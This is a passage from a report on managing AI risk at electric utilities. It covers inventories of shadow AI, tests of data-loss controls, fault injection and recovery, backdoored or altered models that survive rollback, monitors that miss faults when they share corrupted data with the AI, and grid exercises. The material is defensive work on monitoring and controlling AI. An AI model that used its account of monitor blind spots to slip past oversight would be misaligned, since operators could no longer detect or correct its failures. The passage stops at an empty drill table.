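Supplier questionnaires are the main way to find AI inside purchased software. The utility should ask which features use AI, which are on by default, what data they send and to whom, and how much notice the supplier gives before adding more. The answers can be out of date after the next update, and a supplier may not know what its own suppliers have added. An administrator can check some of the answers against the product's settings page.

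*Anonymous staff surveys.* A survey can cover AI use on phones and home computers and can reveal why people avoid the approved tools. Staff may not know which tools the company has approved, so it is better to ask what they used last month to write, translate, calculate or summarise for work. They can't report features they don't recognise as AI, or agents that a former colleague set up. Some will also choose not to report what they use. In TrustedTech's survey, 26% of manufacturing and utilities staff said they cut back on AI because of how colleagues or managers might see them. In a team of three protection engineers, nobody will believe the answers are anonymous, so the company should report results only for larger groups.

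### Estimating how many tools remain unfound

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish there are. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose the example utility finds 60 AI tools in its proxy logs and 40 through a staff survey, and 24 tools appear on both lists. The logs therefore contain 24 of the survey's 40 tools, or 60%. If the survey's tools are typical, the logs contain 60% of all the tools in use, and the total is:

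60 / 0.6 = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The utility has found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different tools, which leaves 24 unfound. (The overlap is also 24, by coincidence.) Because these numbers are small, chance can affect the estimate a good deal. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 81 to 118, so about 5 to 42 tools could be unfound.

That interval assumes that the two searches are independent, so a tool found in the logs is no more likely than any other to turn up in the survey. In practice it is more likely, because both searches tend to find popular tools. A chatbot with hundreds of users will almost certainly appear in both the logs and the survey, but both can easily miss a niche tool with one user. Use was uneven in Akamai's data, where more than 20% of staff used each of the four most popular AI apps but almost none used the thirtieth.

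The table shows a company where this matters. Within each group of tools, the two searches are independent.

| Tools | Number in use | In the logs | In the survey | In both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 40 | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 21.6 |
| Obscure | 160 | 24 (15%) | 16 (10%) | 2.4 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The company would get the same results as the example utility and also estimate that it has 100 tools, but it has 200 and has not found 124 of them. The popular tools inflate the overlap between the two searches, which makes both look more complete than they are. The formula also cannot account for any tools that have no chance of appearing in either search, such as an AI feature that shares a web address with approved software and that staff do not recognise as AI.

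A few errors reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. If the utility blocks a chatbot on its network and staff move to their phones, the chatbot will appear in the survey but may not appear in the logs. Poor matching of names has the same effect. If the utility missed four matches between the two lists, the overlap would drop from 24 to 20 and the estimate would rise to 120. With careful matching, though, the estimate is usually best treated as a minimum.

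A third search, of account permissions, can test this estimate. If there are 100 tools, about 76% of those it finds should already be on the utility's list. Suppose it finds 20 tools and only 8 (40%) are on the list. The total is then more likely to be around 76 / 0.4 = 190, and the utility should keep looking. A New York utility would do well to run the same check before filing the AI inventory that the state now requires.

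The number of tools is a poor measure of risk, because fifty grammar checkers may pose less risk than one agent on a protection engineer's laptop. The utility should first deal with tools that can reach OT data or hold company accounts, then with those that have the heaviest users. In Akamai's data, the average user had 36 AI conversations, while the top 5% of users had at least 144 each and so accounted for at least a fifth of the total.

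### Testing the controls with dummy data

Once the utility has rules and filters, it can test them by having authorised staff break the rules on purpose. Managers give written permission and tell only a few people, so that the staff who monitor the network respond as they normally would. The testers use spare laptops and test accounts with no connection to OT. They should never install an unknown extension on their normal work laptops, because it might read real emails or take over a real session.

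The dummy data describes an invented substation. It has to look real, with settings and diagrams in the company's usual format, so that the filters can recognise it. It also needs a unique name so that testers can search for it in logs and alerts. It must contain no real settings, locations or customer details, since the testers cannot get it back once it reaches an outside service.

The testers then try each form of shadow AI and record what happens. An attempt counts as noticed if it gets through but someone in security identifies it within a day. It counts as reported if that person also tells the engineers responsible for the data. The results here are invented.

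| Attempt | Tries | Blocked | Got through but noticed | Noticed and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a settings file to a chatbot | 20 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Paste part of the file as text | 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Install an AI browser extension | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Turn on an AI feature in approved software | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect an agent to a test mailbox | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The controls blocked 49 of the 100 attempts, but this average is meaningless because the testers chose how many attempts of each kind to make. The rows for each kind are more useful. The filter stops files but lets most pasted text through, and engineers are likely to share settings by pasting them. Nobody monitors approved software for new features. Security noticed ten attempts after they got through, but only four of these led to a call to the engineers. In a real incident, the engineers would need that call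 to decide whether to change the exposed settings.

Repeating the same attempt adds little, as in tests of the switching assistant, so the testers should vary the tool, wording and device, and work from the office and home. A few should try a well-known chatbot through a personal account, since a company may allow the service's web address for business accounts and so let personal accounts through too.

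The utility should also test whether its reviewers catch errors in settings that come from a chatbot. Testers could submit settings files for an invented relay to the normal review process, and put errors like the 9 amps in the earlier example in some of them. They would count how many errors the reviewers catch and how often the reviewers ask where a number came from. The files must stay on a test system and carry a hidden mark that stops anyone from loading them onto a real relay.

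### Bans and approved alternatives

In Netskope's earlier report, 90% of organisations blocked at least some AI apps. Netskope considers this very effective, because the number of apps it tracked rose fivefold in a year while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. But most new apps would have attracted few users anyway, and Netskope cannot count the staff who switched to using AI on their phones.

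Many employees say they would ignore a ban on AI tools. In TrustedTech's survey, 48% of those in IT and telecoms and 36% in architecture, engineering and building said they would keep using the tools even if their employer banned them and might discipline anyone who disobeyed. Lagonsin gives no figure for utilities. Managers also weaken bans. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used shadow AI themselves, and 81% of PagerDuty's respondents thought their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders.

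Offering a good approved tool probably works better. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and US for the security company BlackFog. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of them found it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. This suggests that some would stop doing so if the company offered one. Netskope's traffic data is consistent with this. As the share of AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, the share using personal apps fell from 78% to 47%.

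Although the share of AI users on personal apps fell, their number would have risen, because the average organisation had three times as many AI users by the end of the year. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 used personal apps, and by the end that would have grown to 141 out of 300. The decline in share also stopped around March 2026 and has since reversed slightly. Some people keep both personal and approved accounts, perhaps because the approved tool is slower or refuses certain tasks. A utility should therefore ask its engineers what they use unapproved tools for, and check that the approved one can do the same tasks.

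An approved chatbot protects the data better than an unapproved one, but it can still recommend a protection setting of 9 amps instead of 6. The utility therefore needs an independent calculation of every protection setting, whether a person or an AI tool proposed it. Ofgem's advice to consider both training and technical controls is sensible here, because a filter cannot detect whether an engineer has checked an answer.

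Strict bans still make sense in a few cases, such as on laptops that connect to OT, because few people use them and the potential harm is large. A company can reasonably forbid all unapproved agents and extensions on these laptops and enforce the ban by allowing only listed software to run. For other office staff, a month in which anyone can declare a tool without penalty would probably reveal more unapproved tools than a threat of dismissal.

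### Monitoring and staff privacy

A company has to read what staff write to chatbots to find out what they paste into them. Akamai, which sells products for this purpose, recommends inspecting prompts, responses, uploads and copied text in real time. But people also ask chatbots about their health, their debts and how to complain about their manager. Storing everyone's prompts would put their privacy at risk and create another copy of any relay settings they had pasted.

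Many places have laws that limit how employers monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer had monitored his private messages. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. EU data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new staff written notice.

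A company can build an inventory of AI tools without reading prompts, using records of web addresses, installed extensions and account permissions, and can count the tools by department without naming anyone. It could then inspect content only where the potential harm justifies it, for instance on laptops that hold OT data, and only for material that matches sensitive formats. In Netskope's earlier report, only 3% of AI users at the average organisation broke data policies in a given month, which supports a narrow approach. However, narrow inspection will miss a settings file that someone has photographed or retyped elsewhere.

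Survey answers need stronger protection than logs. If a manager matches them to proxy records and disciplines someone, staff will stop answering honestly, and the utility will lose its best source of information about AI use on phones and personal accounts. An outside firm could run the survey and give the utility only a list of the tools and the number of users in each large group of staff.

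## Testing whether operations continue when AI fails

A company that knows which AI systems it uses can test what would happen if each one failed. Adversarial tests can't replace these tests, because many failures don't involve an attacker. Ofgem also advises companies to plan for recovery.

Saman Zonouz, who leads a power-system security laboratory at Georgia Tech, argues that "the right frame is resilience" and wants to build a grid that keeps operating safely when its AI fails or an attacker takes it over. He thinks it is a mistake to aim for AI that never fails. According to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), his laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems, and even AI that a company installs for security can give attackers a new way in.

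This argument is convincing for the example utility's load forecaster, because reserve generators can cover a bad forecast while dispatchers replace it. It is less convincing for the switching assistant. If the assistant's plan omits the earthing step and a crew member touches a live line, no fallback can undo the injury. Prevention matters most where harm is quick or permanent, and recovery matters most where harm builds slowly enough for someone to step in.

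### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | How testers can cause it on a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The forecasting program crashes | Shut it down |
| Delay | The forecast arrives after the dispatch software needs it | Hold back the output |
| Drift | Errors grow as customers install solar panels | Replay past data with a slowly growing bias |
| Plausible wrong answer | The assistant invents a record that a line is already earthed | Replace some outputs with believable wrong ones |
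| Compromise | An attacker alters the model file | Load a harmless altered model |
| Supplier change or withdrawal | An update makes the assistant's drafts shorter, or the service closes | Change the version unannounced, then cut off access |

An outage is the easiest AI failure to recover from because everyone knows when it began. A delay can be harder to notice because dispatch software may keep using the last forecast it received unless it checks the time stamp. CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), and that hosting it in the cloud can add delay.

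In any of the other four failures, the system can keep producing answers that look normal, so staff keep using them. When someone notices, the company has to work out when the fault began and which decisions relied on the bad output. Its backups may also contain the fault. Suppose the example utility backs up its forecaster every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If an attacker altered the model 45 days before anyone noticed, all 30 copies contain the alteration.

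CISA and its partners say recovery takes longer when AI is hard to explain, because engineers struggle to diagnose errors they can't trace. Poor records make this worse, and the expert Wilden quoted doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what their AI had done.

### The recovery chain

Recovery begins when a person or program monitoring the AI detects the fault. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single output is far from what actually happened, but this works badly for drift. Suppose a utility's daily forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 MW, and the alarm goes off when a forecast is at least 60 MW too low. If the forecasts start to run 10 MW too low on average, the alarm will still go off only about once in five months, and staff may blame it on an unusual day.

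Averaging the errors makes the bias much easier to see. Over 28 days, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of 20/√28, or about 3.8 MW, so a bias of 10 MW would stand out. The real average is often noisier than this because errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar. The utility needs both alarms because the average would take too long to reveal a sudden fault.

Monitors can fail silently too. Before the blackout of August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and operators did not realise for more than an hour, while lines were tripping. Monitors therefore need regular test signals, so that staff can tell whether an absence of alarms means that the grid is normal or that the monitor has failed.

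Next, control passes to the fallback. The company has to decide beforehand who or what makes the switch, and at what threshold. An automatic switch is faster, but it can react to a false alarm or flip back and forth when the error hovers around the threshold. The usual remedy for flipping is to set stricter conditions for returning to the AI than for leaving it. The fallback also needs current data. A conventional forecasting program last updated in spring may not account for a factory that opened in June.

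Staff then contain the cause by cutting off the suspect data feed, stopping other systems from using the model's output, and pausing retraining so that bad readings don't enter the next version. They should first copy the logs and the suspect model, because a hasty restoration can destroy the evidence. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the OT network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to that network, which leaves a compromised model with no open path to the controls. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, which lets investigators separate its actions from those of the staff.

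The fourth step is to restore a "known good state", a saved combination of model, data and settings that the company has tested. Staff look for the newest copy from before the fault, check its digital fingerprint and run it on past days with known results. They also need to clean the training data, or the next retraining may bring the fault back.

Finally, staff return the AI to service. The restored forecaster first runs in the background while dispatchers use the fallback. It takes over only after its forecasts have stayed within an agreed limit for a set period, and staff then monitor it more closely than usual for some time.

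### A worked timeline

Suppose the example utility has extended its load forecaster to predict demand a few minutes ahead. Every five minutes, dispatch software automatically adjusts the power stations' output using the latest forecast. A corrupted data feed then makes the forecast 80 MW too low.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The forecast becomes corrupted, just before a dispatch run |
| 14:12 | A monitor that compares forecasts with measured demand raises an alarm |
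| 14:15 | A conventional forecast takes over, just before a dispatch run |
| 18:15 | The AI forecaster returns to service with a trusted model and data |

The times follow by subtraction:

- Time to detect: 14:12 − 14:00 = 12 minutes
- Time to fall back, once detected: 14:15 − 14:12 = 3 minutes
- Time to restore the AI: 18:15 − 14:00 = 4 hours 15 minutes

The utility had no trustworthy forecast for 12 + 3 = 15 minutes. Dispatch software ran at 14:00, 14:05 and 14:10 during that time, so three five-minute intervals used bad forecasts. The 14:15 run used the conventional forecast.

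Noticing the fault a minute earlier would not have helped, because the fallback would have been ready at 14:14, after the 14:10 run had used the bad forecast. To keep the bad forecast out of that run, the utility would have had to notice the fault by 14:07.

A recovery time objective is the longest time a company will accept before a function is restored. If the utility's objective for forecasting is 20 minutes, it met the objective at 14:15, even though the AI was out of service until the evening. The objective should apply to the function, because customers do not care which program produces the forecast. The company should also specify the point from which it measures recovery time. This recovery took three minutes from the alarm, but that figure leaves out most of the time when the forecast was wrong.

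The quality of the fallback matters because the utility may depend on it for much longer than it used the bad forecast. During the corrupted period, reserves or imports had to supply 80 MW for 15 minutes, or 20 MWh in total. The utility then used the conventional forecast for four hours. If that forecast's average error is 15 MW, against 5 MW for the AI, the extra error over four hours is 10 MW × 4 h = 40 MWh, twice the total from the corrupted period. But the 80 MW error was more dangerous, because a utility with 50 MW in reserve could cover an error of 15 MW but not one of 80 MW. A test report should therefore give the largest error as well as the total.

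One test run is weak evidence of how the next will go. If the utility repeats the test with 20 different faults, it might notice 17 of them in a median of 12 minutes and never notice the other three. A report that gave only the median would leave out those three failures, which are the worst results.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see whether the monitor and fallback respond as planned. CISA and its partners advise companies to start with equipment built for testing, where simple set-ups allow quick repeats, then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from live operations.

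To test the forecaster, the utility can replay a past day on an isolated copy of it, first without a fault and then with one that starts at a known time. Testers record when the alarm goes off, when the fallback takes over and how accurate its forecasts are. Then they remove the fault and check that the AI returns to service only when it should. They should vary the hour and the weather, since a fallback that works on a mild night may be inaccurate during a cold evening peak.

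Some tests have to simulate a fault for weeks. If the supplier of the switching assistant withdraws it, engineers have to write the utility's 1,000 plans a year by hand, or about four per working day. If each plan takes four hours to write and check, that is 16 hours of work a day, but two engineers with seven hours each can provide only 14. After one day they are only half a plan behind, so a one-day test would pass this fallback. After 20 working days they are ten plans behind and maintenance is slipping.

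The utility can also disconnect a test copy from the supplier's cloud to see what it would lose if the supplier's service became unreachable. CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether a product can run on site without a constant connection, and insisting that the operator can switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to tell customers about signs that the AI can give improper advice. The utility can test offline operation and the off switch itself, but it can't easily test whether a supplier will disclose those signs.

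A successful fault injection test is good evidence that the company can handle the faults it tested, but it doesn't show how often those faults will happen, and it can't cover faults that nobody thought of. Few results on recovery have been published. NLR, for example, says it studies grid AI under failure conditions as well as attack, but its public summary lists methods and projects without any recovery times.

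### Running a conventional system alongside the AI

A company can run its conventional forecasting program every day, even while it uses the AI's forecasts. Staff then know that the program works, has current data and can produce a forecast on time. They can also measure how much accuracy they would lose by switching to it. Daily runs test the fallback better than an occasional test does, because they use live data and include unusual conditions as they arise.

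The comparison is weaker evidence about emergencies. Results from a mild year reveal little about how either forecast would perform in record cold. The comparison doesn't test the switch itself, since the dispatch software never has to accept the conventional forecast. When the two forecasts disagree, the gap alone doesn't show which is wrong. The utility should decide in advance which one to use until staff find the error, or dispatchers will lose time arguing.

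### Rollback tests

In a rollback test, staff load an earlier version of the model onto an isolated computer and run it on saved inputs. If the outputs match those the company recorded when it approved that version, the backup is complete and staff know how to restore it. Timing the work shows whether the company could meet its recovery time objective without a fallback.

Rollbacks often fail for mundane reasons, such as the old model needing a code library that the company has since replaced or weather data in a format that the supplier no longer uses. Even a successful rollback can restore an outdated model. If a 30 MW data centre opened after the old model was trained, the model's demand forecasts may be about 30 MW too low until someone corrects them.

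Matching the recorded outputs doesn't prove that the old version was sound, because it may have had the same backdoor when the utility approved it. If an LLM runs on the supplier's computers, the utility can test a rollback only while the supplier keeps the old version available, so the contract should specify how long that will be.

### When the monitor and the AI share corrupted data

A monitor is much less useful if it relies on the same data as the AI. Suppose the example utility's AI forecaster adds 8 MW for each °C, its conventional program adds 7 MW, and both get temperatures from the same supplier. If the supplier's readings are 5 °C too low on a hot afternoon, the AI forecast is 8 × 5 = 40 MW too low and the conventional one is 7 × 5 = 35 MW too low.

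The two forecasts differ by only 5 MW, so a monitor that compares them detects no fault. If a dispatcher switched to the fallback anyway, the forecast would still be 35 MW too low. Readings from a second weather supplier or the utility's own thermometers could reveal the fault before the forecast went out. Measured demand would reveal it later, if the meters were accurate.

Testers can easily miss this weakness if they put the false temperatures directly into the AI. The conventional program still receives true readings, so the forecasts diverge and the alarm goes off. To test what happens when both programs receive false temperatures, testers have to corrupt the feed before it splits.

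Suppose 70 of 100 faults affect only the AI and the other 30 affect the shared feed. If the monitor catches 90% of the first group and none of the second, it catches 63% of all faults, but a test limited to the first group would show a detection rate of 90%.

The switching assistant has a similar problem. The software that checks its drafts uses the equipment register, and the assistant may use it too. If the register still lists a switch that a crew removed last year, a plan that uses that switch will pass the check.

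### Recovery from failures of conventional software

The best real-world figures on recovery concern energy management systems, the conventional software that control rooms use to monitor and operate the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 220 reported failures over three years. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none of the failures led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

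Control rooms evidently cope well when this software fails, although the figures are incomplete. The number of failures reported each year fell from 88 to 74 to 58, but part of the drop probably came from a rule change in April 2019. Since then, companies have had to report a loss of monitoring or control only if it is complete and lasts at least 30 minutes, and many seem to have stopped reporting partial losses. Short outages are probably missing too, which would make the typical failure look longer than it is.

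The count also includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it is reasonable evidence about an AI system that stops but poor evidence about one that keeps giving wrong answers.

Among the 203 failures whose causes NERC had classified, the most common type of root cause was management and organisation, with 67 cases. These included poorly planned work and poorly controlled changes. NERC recommends stronger peer review of design and testing, and a search for gaps in alarms. It also wants companies to run staff drills in restoring the grid without their decision-support tools.

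A joint study by FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC (2017) looked at the harder case of restarting the grid after a blackout without this software. The study team concluded that all participating companies could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. This conclusion is a judgement about plans and preparedness, so it is weaker evidence than a real restoration. Restoring the grid this way also depends on staff who know how to work without the software, and a company could lose those skills after years of relying on AI.

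### The CISA principles

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 has four principles. Companies should understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT at all, set up governance and assurance for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The fourth principle is the most relevant to recovery. It starts from the premise that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the safety of people and physical equipment.

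The kind of oversight depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the company's existing process for approving changes. If it directly influences control, the agencies advise limiting that control unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before operators know about them. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state to create points at which a person can step in.

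Under CISA's guidance, an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. A company should set thresholds at which it goes back to conventional automation or manual control. It should also add the new kinds of failure to its safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. In *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills, who works for NAES, a company that runs power plants, turns this into practical requirements for plant operators. Operators should know when the AI's results are unreliable, how to check them against other sensors and how to carry on without the AI.

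This advice is sensible, and a company could use it to design most of the tests described above, but it is voluntary and sets no maximum time to detect a fault or switch to a fallback. A company could follow every principle and still use a monitor that takes a day to detect a bad forecast. The agencies leave such limits to companies because safe states and timing requirements differ greatly between industries.

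Human operators also need time to catch errors. In the worked timeline, the dispatch software used the bad forecast three times before anyone could exercise the operator's discretion that PJM's Khan calls "more important than ever". An operator who approved every run would have had five minutes to spot the error and would have needed a second source of data to do it. A company that counts on human oversight should therefore test whether its operators can catch realistic faults in the time they normally have.

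### The National Academies workshop

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also made how much control to leave with people a topic for a workshop scheduled for 26 and 27 October 2026. The draft agenda in their *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026) includes a session on critical roles for humans in operating the grid. Smaller groups would discuss whether autonomous operation by AI agents is realistic and how AI could affect reliability. The organisers also asked how operations that use AI can stay reliable and safe. The project's sponsors include Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as charitable foundations.

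Gordon van Welie, formerly of the grid operator ISO New England, chaired the planning committee. Zonouz was a member, and Georgia Tech said beforehand that he would lead a session on cybersecurity and resilience. The National Academies promised written proceedings but do not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The agenda is evidence that the organisers considered autonomous operation an open question, but there is no written record yet of how participants answered it.

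## Exercises that test people and organisations

To find out whether its staff could recover from an AI failure, a company has to run an exercise with the people who would handle a real one. A fault injection test doesn't show this, because the testers know that the AI's forecast is wrong and have agreed beforehand who will switch to the fallback. A dispatcher on an ordinary night shift has to notice the fault among other problems, find out who may switch the AI off, and perhaps forecast demand by hand for the first time in years, while the supplier's engineers may be asleep in another time zone. Few energy companies seem ready, since only three of the 22 energy respondents in the Kiteworks survey had playbooks for AI incidents.

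### Three kinds of exercise

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, a facilitator describes an incident step by step and staff explain what they would do. It takes a few hours and is good at exposing confusion about who has authority. For example, the shift supervisor and the IT manager may each say the other decides whether to switch off the load forecaster at 3 a.m. But a tabletop cannot show whether anyone would notice the fault, because the facilitator tells them about it.

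In a simulator drill, dispatchers work at copies of their usual screens, connected to a simulated grid. The facilitator can introduce a bad forecast without announcing it and time the response. Dispatchers probably respond faster than they would in real operations, because people in a drill expect trouble.

A full-scale exercise involves many departments or companies, often for a day or more. It can show whether they can reach each other and agree on priorities. But so much happens at once that it can be hard to work out what caused a delay.

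| Question | Tabletop | Simulator drill | Full-scale exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would staff notice the fault? | No | Yes | Only if some staff work on simulators |
| Who may switch the AI off? | Yes, on paper | Yes, under time pressure | Yes, across departments |
| Can operators do the work by hand? | No | Yes, for a few hours | Yes, if they actually do the work |
| Would the supplier answer? | Only if someone phones | Only if someone phones | Yes, if the supplier takes part |

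A supplier that sends its best engineer to a planned exercise may still leave its support line unstaffed at night. The utility can check the line with an unannounced night-time call, if the contract allows it.

### GridEx

GridEx is the largest grid exercise in North America. NERC's information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, has run it every two years since 2011. Utilities respond to a simulated cyber and physical attack without touching the live grid. Executives and government officials discuss the wider decisions in a separate session.

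Participants in GridEx VI, in November 2021, found that communications were "severely strained", which could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday, a security news site. The next exercise, in November 2023, involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, reports that the scenario included backups that seemed corrupted and a key IT employee nobody could reach. The recommendations included finding better ways to send critical data between control centres, according to the American Public Power Association.

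GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025. Graham, in *GridEx VIII*, counts more than 370 organisations, and 70% more small and medium utilities than in 2023. Graham is in charge of security at a North Dakota power cooperative. Utilities with few staff could use a cut-down version called GridEx-in-a-Box, or a ready-made tabletop with slides and notes for the facilitator. NERC published the lessons on 2 March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three recommendations:

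- Reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across a region, should improve their communication with the council that represents the industry to government in emergencies.
- Military bases should work with the industry to establish how much reliable power they need.
- Governments should identify legal ways for companies to deal with hostile drones.

None of these published summaries mentions the failure or compromise of an AI system. GridEx still provides useful evidence about communications, because a utility has to reach the same people whether it has lost a server or a forecasting model. It provides much less evidence about detection, because a bad forecast can look normal for hours while a wiped server is obvious. The summaries also give recommendations rather than scores, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly utilities responded or how many failed.

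GridEx participants adapt the central scenario to their own operations, so a utility could add an AI fault and run that part of the exercise on a simulator. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx, built realistic simulator scenarios for earlier exercises at a control centre in Connecticut, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). Registration for the 2027 exercise, GridEx IX, had opened by October 2026.

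### Restoration and AI incident exercises

The US Department of Energy runs an exercise called Liberty Eclipse. Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security products, describes it in *3 Lessons Learned from the Liberty Eclipse Exercise and GridEx VII* as bringing together staff from security operations centres and OT. In November 2018 the exercise moved to Plum Island, off Long Island, where utility staff and researchers practised restarting an isolated grid during a simulated cyberattack. This was a much harder test than a discussion because they had to get real equipment working again. The department does not appear to have published results on how participants in its exercises coped with a failed or compromised AI system.

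CISA has run two exercises in which AI was the target. More than 50 specialists from government and industry attended the first, in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, the four-hour exercise simulated a security incident in an AI-enabled system. The second, in San Francisco that September, involved an AI system in financial services. The exercises aimed to find out how companies and governments should share information and work together after such incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

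The exercises led to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide published in January 2025 to what a company should report about an AI incident, and to whom. The guide would help the example utility if someone tampered with its forecaster, because other utilities may use the same product. But both were tabletop exercises about cooperation between organisations, and neither tested whether a control room could keep operating without its AI.

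The UK government's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026) promises a joint exercise for industry and government, based on a sophisticated cyberattack on the energy system, by the end of 2026. It also promises a tabletop exercise for chief executives by the end of 2028. Neither commitment mentions AI.

### What NERC's standards require

GridEx is voluntary, but NERC's standards make some exercises compulsory.

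| Standard | What the company must test | How often |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | Its response to a cyber incident | Every 15 months |
| CIP-003 | The same, for systems whose loss would have a low impact on the grid | Every 36 months |
| CIP-009 | Its plans for recovering important control systems | Every 15 months |
| EOP-008 | Its ability to carry on after losing its main control centre | Every year |

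A tabletop exercise is enough to meet most of these testing requirements. Kitchens explains in *Cyber Security Incident Response Testing* that CIP-008 lets a company count its response to a real incident, a paper drill or tabletop, or an operational exercise as a test. CIP-009 offers the same choice, but also requires companies to check a sample of their backup data every 15 months and, for the highest-impact systems, to carry out an actual recovery in a realistic environment every 36 months.

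EOP-008 is more demanding. It applies to the organisations that balance supply and demand or operate the transmission grid. Their plans must allow no more than two hours to get backup arrangements fully working. In an annual test, they must show how long this takes and then run on those arrangements for at least two hours. If the backup control centre has no AI, the exercise also tests whether they can work without it. If it uses the same model and data feed as the main centre, dispatchers will get the same bad forecast at both.

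These rules cover AI tools only in some cases. Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, lists what an incident must affect before a company has to report it. The main category is systems that perform reliability tasks for the high-voltage grid, including any AI tool that is part of one. But NERC defines a cyber incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so the incident standards do not cover a model that drifts or a supplier that withdraws its product. The rules probably don't cover the example utility's day-ahead forecaster and switching assistant, but they could cover the version that adjusts power stations every five minutes, because its errors could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

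FERC has started to look at AI in its audits. A staff report of 13 October 2026, summarised in *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the security standards cover. Companies generally had controls on the tools but handled the tools' access differently. FERC's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. The staff report links these tools to existing rules on who may access systems and information, and creates no new standard. A company could therefore pass every required test without practising for the failure of an AI tool.

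### Excessive trust in AI

People who rely on an automated aid often stop checking it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event that the gauges still showed, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

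Steady performance by an automated system seems to make people less watchful. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers an automatic monitor while they carried out two other tasks. The volunteers noticed 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. An AI forecaster that has worked well for a year may therefore get the least scrutiny, especially from a busy dispatcher.

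These experiments used simple tasks and people with little training, so the percentages will not apply to a control room. Experienced dispatchers know more than these participants about what a normal evening looks like, but they also have more to do.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images, who missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Engineers who check the switching assistant's drafts will probably do much better in a test where half the drafts have a missing step than in ordinary work, where perhaps 2% do. The utility could instead slip an occasional faulty draft into the normal review queue over several months, using jobs that it never sends to a crew.

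### Loss of manual skill

Evidence from aviation suggests that people keep some skills longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems turned off. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, a dispatcher might still know how to call up a power station but struggle to estimate how much power the evening peak will need.

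Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without the AI, that share fell to 22.4%. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The drop is still concerning because it happened to experienced staff within months.

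None of these studies involved grid operators, so a utility has to measure the loss of skill among its own staff. It should start before they depend on the AI, so that it has a baseline for later results. Every three months, the example utility could ask each dispatcher to forecast one past day by hand and each engineer to write one switching plan without the assistant. This gives them practice and shows whether their work is getting worse.

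### A drill for the example utility

The following drill tests the forecaster that the example utility uses for its five-minute dispatch. Two dispatchers and a shift supervisor work in a training simulator with no connection to the real grid, which another crew is running. The three know it is a drill, but not that it concerns the forecaster. Every phone call with anyone outside the room begins with the word "exercise".

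| Time | What the crew sees or hears | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
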